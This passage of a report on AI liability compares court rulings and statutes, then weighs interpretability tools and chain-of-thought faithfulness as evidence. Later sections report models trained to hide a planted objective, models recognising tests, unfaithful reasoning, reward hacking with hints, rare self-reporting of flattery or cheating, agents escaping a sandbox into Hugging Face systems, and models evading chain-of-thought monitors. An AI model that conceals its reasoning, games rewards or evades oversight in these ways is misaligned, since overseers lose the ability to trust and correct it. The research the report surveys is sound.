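Vetrugno sees these rulings converging, and the law firm SKW Schwarz reads the case law similarly. On this reading, if people understand an output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text. The Federal Court of Justice can confirm or reject this view in the Hamm appeal. Until it does, the lower courts' agreement is good evidence of where German law is heading but does not settle the matter.

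### How much depends on the remedy?

| | Georgia | Hangzhou | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defamation | General tort law, and an alleged promise | A company's right to its reputation |
| Remedy sought | Damages | Damages | Injunction |
| Did the claimant have to prove fault? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company's efforts to prevent errors | Evidence of reasonable care | Evidence of reasonable care | No defence |
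| Warnings and users' ability to check | The reader did not take the output as fact | Warnings met the duty to inform users | No defence |
| Result | OpenAI won | The developer won | Google lost on most points |

Much of the difference between Georgia and Munich comes from what the claimants asked for. The claims in Georgia and Hangzhou were for damages, which compensate for past harm, and they required proof that the company had been careless. The Munich claim was for an injunction, which is meant to prevent a repeat. The Munich judgment, LG München I (2026), states that a person can be liable for such an interference whether or not they were at fault. The Georgia judge did not treat one error as proof of carelessness, since some errors are inevitable, while the Munich judges saw the possibility of another error as a reason to grant an injunction.

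If the Munich publisher had sued for damages instead, section 823 of the German Civil Code would have required it to show intent or negligence. Google could have brought evidence of its efforts, as OpenAI did, but would have had to explain why a similar text was still appearing eight days after the lawyer's letter. If Walters had asked a German court only for an order, neither OpenAI's leading position in the industry nor his lack of any loss would have defeated the claim. He would still have needed to show a risk of repetition, which might have been harder for an answer that one journalist got after several attempts than for a search that Google itself suggested.

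German courts fine a company for breaching an injunction only if it was to blame for the breach, so Google might avoid a fine if the statement reappeared despite every reasonable precaution. The Munich order therefore does not require a technical guarantee that the statement will never reappear, although Google would have to persuade a court that its precautions had been good enough.

The remedy is only part of the explanation. The Georgia judge gave weight to warnings that the only known reader had seen and taken seriously. The Munich judges were considering a text that anyone looking up the publisher might read, and that gave no sign it might be unreliable. Goldman points out that if a disclaimer is enough to defeat a defamation claim, such lawsuits are pointless. Inforrm doubts that courts will keep assuming users are sceptical as AI becomes more accurate and more widely trusted. The Georgia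 ruling is therefore a poor guide to cases where people believed the output, as the pharmacy's customer did when given the wrong dose.

The Hangzhou court was dealing with a promise and the Munich court with a false accusation, which accounts for their other apparent disagreement, over whether a model's output is attributable to the company that runs it. A promise binds a company only if the company meant to be bound or somebody could reasonably think it did, whereas a false accusation damages a reputation regardless of intent.

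As far as the published accounts show, none of the three courts asked why the model had generated the false statement. In Georgia and Hangzhou, the evidence was about what the company had done to reduce errors and warn users, and in Munich it was mostly about whether the statement was true and whether the linked pages supported it. None of the cases was decided on causation, where an explanation of the model's output might have been more useful.

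### California's ban on blaming the AI

OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer did not argue that the AI had caused the harm by itself, but Air Canada came closer to doing so. In 2022 its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, uses the case as an illustration and notes that there were no examples of such a defence succeeding.

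California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may offer evidence that somebody else was at fault.

The version of the bill the committee analysed in June 2025 lacked these exceptions. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The final text expressly protects evidence on all three.

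If the pharmacy's customer sued in California, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the chatbot had produced the wrong dose on its own. It could argue that it had taken reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the two strengths being confused, that more training would not have changed the answer, or that the pharmacy had switched off a filter. The customer would still have to prove every element of her claim. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said the earlier version would not make it any easier for claimants to prove their case.

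The banned defence may be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. A developer may not argue that "the model acted autonomously", but may offer evidence that "the model did something that nobody could have predicted" to show that the harm was unforeseeable. The English Taskforce reached a similar position without legislation. It would let a developer rely on unforeseeability but not on autonomy alone. On this reading, the statute removes an argument that was already weak, and would have allowed OpenAI's whole defence against Walters.

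### China's Supreme People's Court

On 7 September 2026, China's highest court published 24 provisions on how judges should decide disputes involving AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the provisions are a judicial policy document with considerable authority in practice, although they create no new law and are not a formal judicial interpretation.

In its provisions on AI, the Supreme People's Court made fault the general rule for harm involving AI, as the Hangzhou court had done for chatbots. According to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), this rule applies except where legislation expressly imposes strict liability or presumes fault. The provisions also cover liability for AI products and accidents involving self-driving cars, so strict liability may still apply to other kinds of AI even though the Hangzhou court considered a chatbot a service.

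Zhao reports that judges assessing fault should consider how autonomous and how transparent the system was, what risks it posed, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how far they could foresee and control those risks. Explainability and control therefore help determine whether a company was at fault, but neither is required for liability. The list leaves open whether a model's opacity excuses its developer or counts against it. Liang reads earlier Chinese cases as showing that courts expect more of a provider that has more control and earns more from the service.

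The court also adapted a rule that the Civil Code applies to online platforms. If someone notifies a provider that its model is generating text that violates their reputation or privacy, and the provider does not promptly take measures such as stopping that output, the provider is liable for the resulting harm. Users can also be liable if they deliberately prompt a model to generate such material, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). A person facing serious and irreversible harm can seek a swift court order.

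A notice rule suits errors that nobody can predict individually. A provider may not have known that its model would accuse a particular person of fraud, but it can try to block the accusation once it has been told. The Munich judges left open whether Google's duty to check an overview might begin only when somebody complained, but they refused to limit that duty to obvious violations. On the Munich facts, a Chinese court might well have held Google liable for harm after the complaints of February 2026, though probably not for the first overview in January. Google would have disputed whether the complaints were detailed enough, as it did in Munich.

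Chinese providers do not always win hallucination cases. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), whose title begins "Technology is not an exemption card", mentions the Hangzhou ruling alongside another case, in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented criminal offences. It also reports that members of the Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee wanted developers and providers to take more responsibility for safety.

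According to Zhao, a developer that denies copyright infringement may have to produce evidence about its training data, its training records and how its model operates. The Supreme People's Court left open how judges should treat training on copyrighted works without permission. Disputes over what a model's weights contain raise further questions.

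## What can interpretability techniques establish about the inside of a network?

If a court has to decide why a model generated a false statement, an interpretability researcher could give evidence about the network's internal calculations. The value of that evidence would depend on the method used, because some methods show only that the network contained a piece of information, while others show that the information affected the answer.

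A language model processes text in layers, often dozens. For every token, each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Anyone who has the weights can record these numbers, or change them and let the calculation continue, but it is hard to find out what the numbers represent.

In the pharmacy example, the woman told the chatbot which strength of medicine she had, and it gave her the volume for the other strength. The strength on her label may not have reached the later layers, or it may have reached them but had no effect on the volume. An engineer would fix these two faults differently, and the chat log does not show which one occurred.

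### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple formula for reading one fact from the activations. To build one for the pharmacy, a researcher could write 2,000 dosage questions, half about the stronger bottle and half about the weaker. She would run them through the model and save the activations h from one layer each time. She would then fit this formula:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability that the bottle is the stronger one. If the probe is right on 98 per cent of new questions, that layer contains information about the strength in a form that a simple formula can extract.

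A probe can establish at most that the information is present in the network. The model might not use it, just as a hospital file may record an allergy that no doctor looked up. The probe may also have detected something that merely correlates with the strength, such as a brand name, so a careful researcher would vary the brand independently of the strength.

Probes were especially popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to look for grammatical categories and sentence length in the activations of language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the mere presence of information. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats probes as useful clues but not as mechanistic explanations, which have to hold up when tested by an experiment on the network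 itself.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether particular activations inside a network affect its answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, value such experiments because they can disprove a hypothesis about the network.

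Suppose a customer needs 500 mg of the medicine. The stronger bottle contains 50 mg per ml, so the right answer is 10 ml. The weaker one contains 25 mg per ml, so the right answer is 20 ml. Before the software picks a token, the model gives every candidate a raw score. The researcher subtracts the score for "20" from the score for "10" in three runs:

- **Clean run.** The prompt names the stronger bottle. The difference is +4, which makes "10" about 55 times as likely as "20".
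- **Corrupted run.** The same prompt names the weaker bottle. The difference is −2, so "20" is about 7 times as likely as "10".
- **Patched run.** The prompt still names the weaker bottle, but the researcher replaces layer 15's activations at the word for the strength with those from the clean run. The difference is now +2.5, and "10" is about 12 times as likely as "20".

She then calculates a normalised effect, which is 0 if the patch changed nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean result:

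(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

The activations she copied therefore affect the volume the model gives, which no probe could have shown. But 0.75 is not a share of responsibility. Patching layer 20 instead might give 0.6, and the two effects would add up to more than 1 because the same information passes through both layers.

The result also does not show that the model needs these activations to answer correctly. To test that, the researcher would copy the corresponding activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. If the difference fell only from 4 to 3, the model would still strongly favour the right answer, presumably because other activations also carry the strength.

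The model answered both invented prompts correctly, so the experiment doesn't explain why it gave the injured woman a wrong answer. To find out, the researcher would have to rerun the woman's conversation. During the rerun, the researcher could copy in activations from a reworded version that the model answered correctly, and look for the ones that correct the dose.

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching can show that certain activations matter without showing what they represent. That can be hard to work out because a neuron, a single unit in the network, often responds to several things that seem unrelated. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

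Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to untangle the concepts. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. From the activations h it computes a strength for every feature, f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds an approximate copy of the activations, ĥ = W_d f + b_d. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make this quantity small:

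‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The squared distance measures how badly the copy differs from the original. The sum penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A large λ makes the lists of features shorter and easier to read, but it also makes the copy less accurate.

A researcher then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "strength of a medicine". She can claim only that the activations split approximately into features, many of which people can label. The network may not calculate in those units. Barez and colleagues describe common failures, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Two expert witnesses could therefore present a court with different lists of features for the same network.

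In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Plain linear probes did better than detectors built on the autoencoders' features, particularly on kinds of prompt missing from the training data. The comparison favoured probes in one respect, because the researchers knew in advance what they wanted to detect, whereas the main attraction of a sparse autoencoder is that it might reveal something nobody thought to look for. The result still influenced the team. In December 2025, Smith, Neel Nanda and other team members announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards whatever methods measurably help with a safety problem.

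### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic try to trace how a model gets from one prompt to one answer. They build a "replacement model", using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed on a small 18-layer network. The replacement has 30 million features in place of the original model's neurons and approximately reproduces its activations. "Error nodes", which nobody can interpret, make up the remaining difference. The team also copies the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, without explaining them. The resulting attribution graph shows which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the answer.

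"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model answered with "Austin". In the paper's attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also showed a shortcut from Dallas directly to "Austin", alongside this two-step route.

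The team checked the graph by experimenting on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results. The swap is good evidence that the Texas step affected the answer.

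Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model may also reach the right answer through steps that the original never takes. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, so the figure is weak evidence of how today's tools perform on today's models. It still points to a problem for litigation, because an expert witness has to explain the model's response to the prompt that led to the injury and can't choose prompts that suit the tools, as researchers can.

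### From "represented" to "absent"

An expert in the pharmacy case might try to establish any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. **Represented:** the model's activations contain information about the strength of the medicine.
2. **Used:** that information affects the volumes it gives.
3. **Caused this output:** a particular mechanism led to the wrong volume in the woman's conversation.
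4. **Nothing else caused it:** no other mechanism would have produced the wrong volume.
5. **Absent:** the model contains no mechanism that would produce a dangerous dose in response to any prompt.

A probe can support only the claim that the information is represented. Patching can show that the model uses it. If the researcher can rerun the woman's conversation, patching or an attribution graph may also identify a cause of that particular answer. The last two claims are much harder to establish because they concern the whole network, not just the part the researcher has understood.

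Tools such as autoencoders reconstruct a network's activations only in part. If an autoencoder captures 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, the mechanism that led a model to give the wrong dose could lie in the other 20 per cent. Even a numerically small difference in the activations can decide between two tokens with similar scores.

Networks also have backup mechanisms. In the Dallas example, a researcher who blocked only the two-step route might still get "Austin" through the shortcut and wrongly conclude that the two-step route had played no part. The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so neither passes the but-for test of causation.

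Several explanations may also fit the same behaviour. The model might divide the dose by the strength, or it might reproduce volumes that often appear next to each strength on the web. The two methods give identical answers on common doses. Asking more varied questions could distinguish them, but there may be a third method that nobody has thought of. Sengupta and colleagues cite recent theoretical work that casts doubt on whether a behaviour has a single correct mechanistic explanation.

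To show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, researchers would have to rule it out for every possible prompt. In practice they can only search for it and report how good their search is. Suppose 10 in every 100 models have a dangerous hidden objective, and an audit detects 60 per cent of these with no false alarms. It would detect 6 models and pass 94, including 4 dangerous ones, so a pass would reduce the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. If the audit detected 95 per cent, a pass would reduce it to about 0.6 per cent. The only way to measure the detection rate is to plant objectives in models and see whether auditors find them, and planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

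### A model with a planted objective

In a study published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted such an objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. According to these documents, the reward models that score answers during training share 52 odd preferences, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. The three teams that had the weights and the training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

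This is encouraging, but the result depended heavily on access to the training data. In a follow-up, other researchers at Anthropic gave the investigation to an AI agent. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on ordinary text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the vector accurately. The paper's autoencoders captured between 60 and 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

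An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the planted model with different sets of tools. To succeed, its report had to establish that the model's odd habits came from knowledge of documented flaws in reward models. The main results were:

- Agents with the new tool could find this root cause without any access to the training data.
- Sparse autoencoders, trained on ordinary text, did not reliably help with any combination of tools.
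- The new tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agents found. It mostly helped them connect a habit to its cause.
- Agents that could search only the pre-training documents often found the fake study almost at once, and the new tool gave them no further benefit.

The last result may matter most to a court, because an order to disclose training documents could reveal as much as an examination of the network, and lawyers are already used to reviewing documents. But the agents did worse when they could search all the training data, because they tended to look first in the post-training records, which did not contain the study.

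The researchers also had information that an outside auditor would lack. They applied the tool just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located features for flaws in reward models. A version trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often produced text that mentioned particular odd habits but never reward models. An auditor who chose that layer could have missed the root cause and reported in good faith that they had found nothing.

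### Failures in a frontier model

Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated faults in it that nobody had planted. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the interpretability tool's text output repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, well before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that the cause was training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

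This explanation is close to what a claimant would want because it traces an odd output to an identifiable mistake by the developer. It is convincing mainly because the researchers found the faulty examples. The tool's text gave them the idea to look.

In another case, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. An attribution graph supported the explanation that the model had already worked out 491 and relied more on this than on the tool's result. The natural language autoencoder also produced references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive, so a lawyer who quoted only the references to deception would mislead a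 jury.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the paragraphs also often make false claims about the text the model had been reading, which anyone can check, and that more training did not reduce the rate. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens. Nobody can check claims about the model's "beliefs" in the same way, because all of these checks relied on the text itself.

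The researchers therefore tested such claims indirectly. To estimate how often Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test without saying so, they picked 50 tokens from each response and marked the response as "aware" if the tool's text for any of them referred to an evaluation. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4 per cent) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The rate also tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

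This matters for negligence because developers rely on tests to show that they took care. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Evidence from inside the network could show how reliable a good test result is. That evidence is imprecise, though. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the new tool detected the model's awareness of being tested less often than the model expressed it in writing, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to represent a response several thousand tokens long.

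### Optimists and sceptics

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in a blog post that neural networks are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, one of his examples was a neuron in an old image-recognition model that seemed to mix unrelated concepts because it responded to both cars and cats. He found that it responded to a V shape common to both. In November, Cammarata and his colleagues extended the idea to language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that researchers can predict when they will activate. If this holds for the largest models, experts may not need separately trained features, and two experts would at least be discussing the same units.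 Goodfire sells interpretability products, so independent replications would carry more weight.

Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. It is unclear how to measure such a percentage, but few people in the field would claim to be close to a complete explanation.

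In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticize the methods of many studies, which use small models and simplified tasks, often the prediction of a single token, and do not compare their methods with simpler alternatives. The chatbot's answer to the woman consisted of many tokens, and an early one could have influenced the dose. The researchers still consider partial results useful because they can rule out some explanations. For example, an expert who showed that the label's strength reached the later layers would rule out one of the two possible faults in the pharmacy case.

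Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. It used to aim mainly at a full understanding of networks, but now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring models from the inside and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that the company needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems.

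Sceptics can fairly point out that the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have full access to frontier models, no longer put complete explanation first. Optimists can fairly reply that Anthropic changed course partly because its tools had become useful for investigations. These points are compatible for legal purposes, because claimants and defendants mostly need to know what went wrong on one occasion, and research is moving towards that question. Methods for reading intermediate concepts are also improving. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* a method that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier methods, although they asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

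A regulator who wanted proof that a model was safe would get less help. Sengupta and colleagues hope that certifiers and insurers will one day rely on circuits they can inspect, but this would require evidence that nothing dangerous lies outside those circuits. Developers do not claim to have such evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. The argument also relies on experience with earlier models and with deliberately bad training. Anthropic lists among the argument's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

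### What an expert could tell a court

Applied to the pharmacy's chatbot, the five findings would support testimony along these lines:

| Finding | What an expert could say | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Represented | "The activations contained the fact that this was the stronger bottle." | Whether the strength was lost early on or went unused later |
| Used | "On similar questions, changing this information changes the volume." | Which precautions were worth trying |
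| Caused this output | "When we reran her conversation and replaced these activations, the volume was correct." | How the error arose, but not whether the developer was careless |
| Nothing else caused it | "We found no other route, but our tools cover only part of the network." | Little without other evidence |
| Absent | "We searched and found nothing. The same search finds 60 per cent of the faults we plant." | Whether the developer looked hard enough before release |

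Testimony about what caused a particular output depends on someone having kept the model and the conversation. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either, so nobody was in a position to use interpretability tools on it. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report.

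Most of these methods require the model's weights, as Orgad and colleagues point out, and the developers of frontier models usually keep those secret. An injured customer would therefore also need the developer's cooperation or a court order. Companies can choose to give outsiders considerable access. After a misconfiguration let some of its models reach the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. The agreement included access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

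A judge would also need a way to recognise what Sengupta and colleagues call "explanation theater", a convincing account of the network that fails under scrutiny. The judge could ask whether the expert predicted the effect of an intervention before carrying it out, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their labels. Other useful questions are how many other explanations the expert tested, and whether the method had worked on faults whose cause was already known. An expert who had read the activations but never changed them could not tell the court what had caused the wrong dose.

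## Can a model's own account of its reasoning serve as an explanation?

To examine a network's activations, an expert needs the weights and usually the developer's cooperation. It is much easier to read a chain of thought, the text in which many models write out their reasoning before they answer.

Suppose the log of the injured woman's conversation contains a note she never saw. According to the note, she needs 500 mg and the medicine contains 25 mg per ml, so the dose is 500 ÷ 25 = 20 ml. But her bottle contained 50 mg per ml, so the right dose was 10 ml. The note seems to explain the error because it contains the wrong strength.

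Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so writing "25 mg per ml" can affect the division that follows, much as people do long sums more reliably on paper. Developers encourage this written reasoning in post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so the training doesn't ensure that the reasoning accurately records how the model reached that answer.

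Lawyers are tempted to treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation because it is in ordinary language, the developer can store it with a time stamp, and it reads like the testimony of someone thinking aloud. Some researchers also rely on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought. In about 22 per cent, a method or safety argument depended on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

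### Plausible or faithful?

The note about the dose is plausible, since anyone can follow it to 20 ml, but it may not be faithful. The model might have settled on 20 ml first and then written down a strength that gives that dose, and the log would look the same.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- **Causal relevance:** each written step makes a difference to the conclusion.
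- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion depends on the written reasoning and not on some unstated factor.
- **Completeness:** the text includes every critical cause, though not every computation.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic.

Requiring a model's account of its reasoning to be sound is awkward in a lawsuit, because a faithful account has to include any mistake the model made. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't a strict requirement, since a model can reason incorrectly.

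An expert who can rerun the model could test whether the note mattered. Suppose she keeps the original note, has the model write the answer 100 times, and gets 20 ml 97 times. She then changes "25" to "50", deletes the rest of the note and lets the model continue. If it now gives 10 ml in 95 of 100 runs, the written strength clearly affects the dose. If it still gives 20 ml in 90 runs, the note had little effect on the dose.

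Even the first result would not explain why the model wrote "25" when the customer had typed "50". Barez and colleagues add that an edited passage may be one the model would never write, and its answer may change for that reason alone.

### The hint experiment

Researchers often test completeness by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 models whose weights are public:

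1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, say C. One hint attributes that answer to a Stanford professor, and another claims that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key.
3. Keep only the runs in which the answer changes to C. Only the hint has changed, so it presumably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint. Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge.

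The faithfulness rate is the share of answer-changing hints that the model acknowledged. Young's judge found acknowledgements in 7,161 of the 10,276 runs where a hint changed the answer, or 69.7 per cent. Individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models did not reliably score higher.

Young adapted the design from a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which reported much lower rates, 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Chen's team also found that models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned those hints in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. Reasoning that omitted a hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a judge should not trust an account just because it is detailed.

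DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness score varies widely between studies. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, reported 59 per cent, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young got 74.8 per cent, and suggests the difference arose because his hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. When he classified the same 10,276 texts using a different method, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. An expert witness who gave a court a single figure for a model's faithfulness would overstate how precisely it can be measured.

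How often the reasoning acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. In Young's experiment, the reasoning acknowledged 79 per cent of the hints about unauthorised access, 54 per cent of those about the professor, and only 36 per cent of those saying that the model had chosen the same answer before. If the pharmacy's customer had mentioned that her sister takes 20 ml, that remark might have influenced the answer without appearing in the note.

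The final answers were even less informative. A rougher keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A claimant who has only the final answer may therefore lack the most useful evidence.

The problem also appears without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models, when tested on ordinary questions, gave the same yes-or-no answer to logically contradictory questions and wrote a different line of reasoning to support it each time. Barez and colleagues describe models that miscalculate a step, such as writing that one side of a triangle is 16 cm, and later use the correct 13 cm without comment. Anyone following the written steps would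 have reached a different answer from the model's.

### Incomplete, or unfaithful?

A model's account of its reasoning can leave out a cause and still be true in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments treat incomplete accounts as false. A network makes many calculations in parallel, so any short text about them has to leave some out.

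They ran the hint experiment on three small models, and by its measure at least 80 per cent of the texts were unfaithful. They then tested those texts in other ways, such as replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of these texts passed another test, so the written reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it omitted the hint.

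They also had the models write the reasoning many times. One model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, which suggests that selectivity accounts for only some of the omissions.

In a lawsuit, there is only one original account of the model's reasoning. An expert could rerun the conversation and see which factors recur, but a cause that appears in one of 16 new accounts may not have affected the original output. Zaman and Srivastava give courts a good reason not to treat the omission of a factor as proof that the rest of the account is false. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable degree of it dangerous.

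### Asking the model afterwards

The customer could also ask the chatbot why it told her to take 20 ml. It would generate a new answer, which may have little to do with how it produced the first one.

Lindsey and colleagues, who used attribution graphs to trace the Dallas example, found a clear case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features acted like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size while others worked on the addition. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying digits from one column to the next and did not mention the lookup table.

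Models' reports about themselves have some value. Young cites earlier research showing that language models can predict to a significant degree whether they will answer a question correctly. A developer could use such predictions to send doubtful dosage questions to a pharmacist. But a model can predict an error without identifying its cause.

Models are also poor at reporting their own misbehaviour. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which four reasoning models could use a tool to notify a human or an AI monitor when they had, for example, flattered a user or cheated to get a reward. When the tool was optional, they reported themselves in about 16 per cent of the cases that warranted it, and never when the misbehaviour was severe. A developer would be unwise to rely on its models to report such incidents.

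### Reading the text for warning signs

Companies already use written reasoning to monitor AI agents. A second model reads the agent's reasoning as it works and raises an alarm if, for example, the agent plans to get around a security check. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes, as long as the text helps to identify harmful behaviour. A plan to break into a server is worth investigating even if the text omits some of the reasons for it.

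The case for monitoring a model's written reasoning is strongest when the model cannot do the task without writing. Each pass through the network's layers allows limited calculation, so on a long problem the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this as one of two reasons why monitoring works, the other being that models have difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning even when told to.

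Both reasons are weaker than they were a year ago. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". OpenAI also found that the model could control what it wrote in its reasoning much better than its predecessors could. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take 6 minutes.

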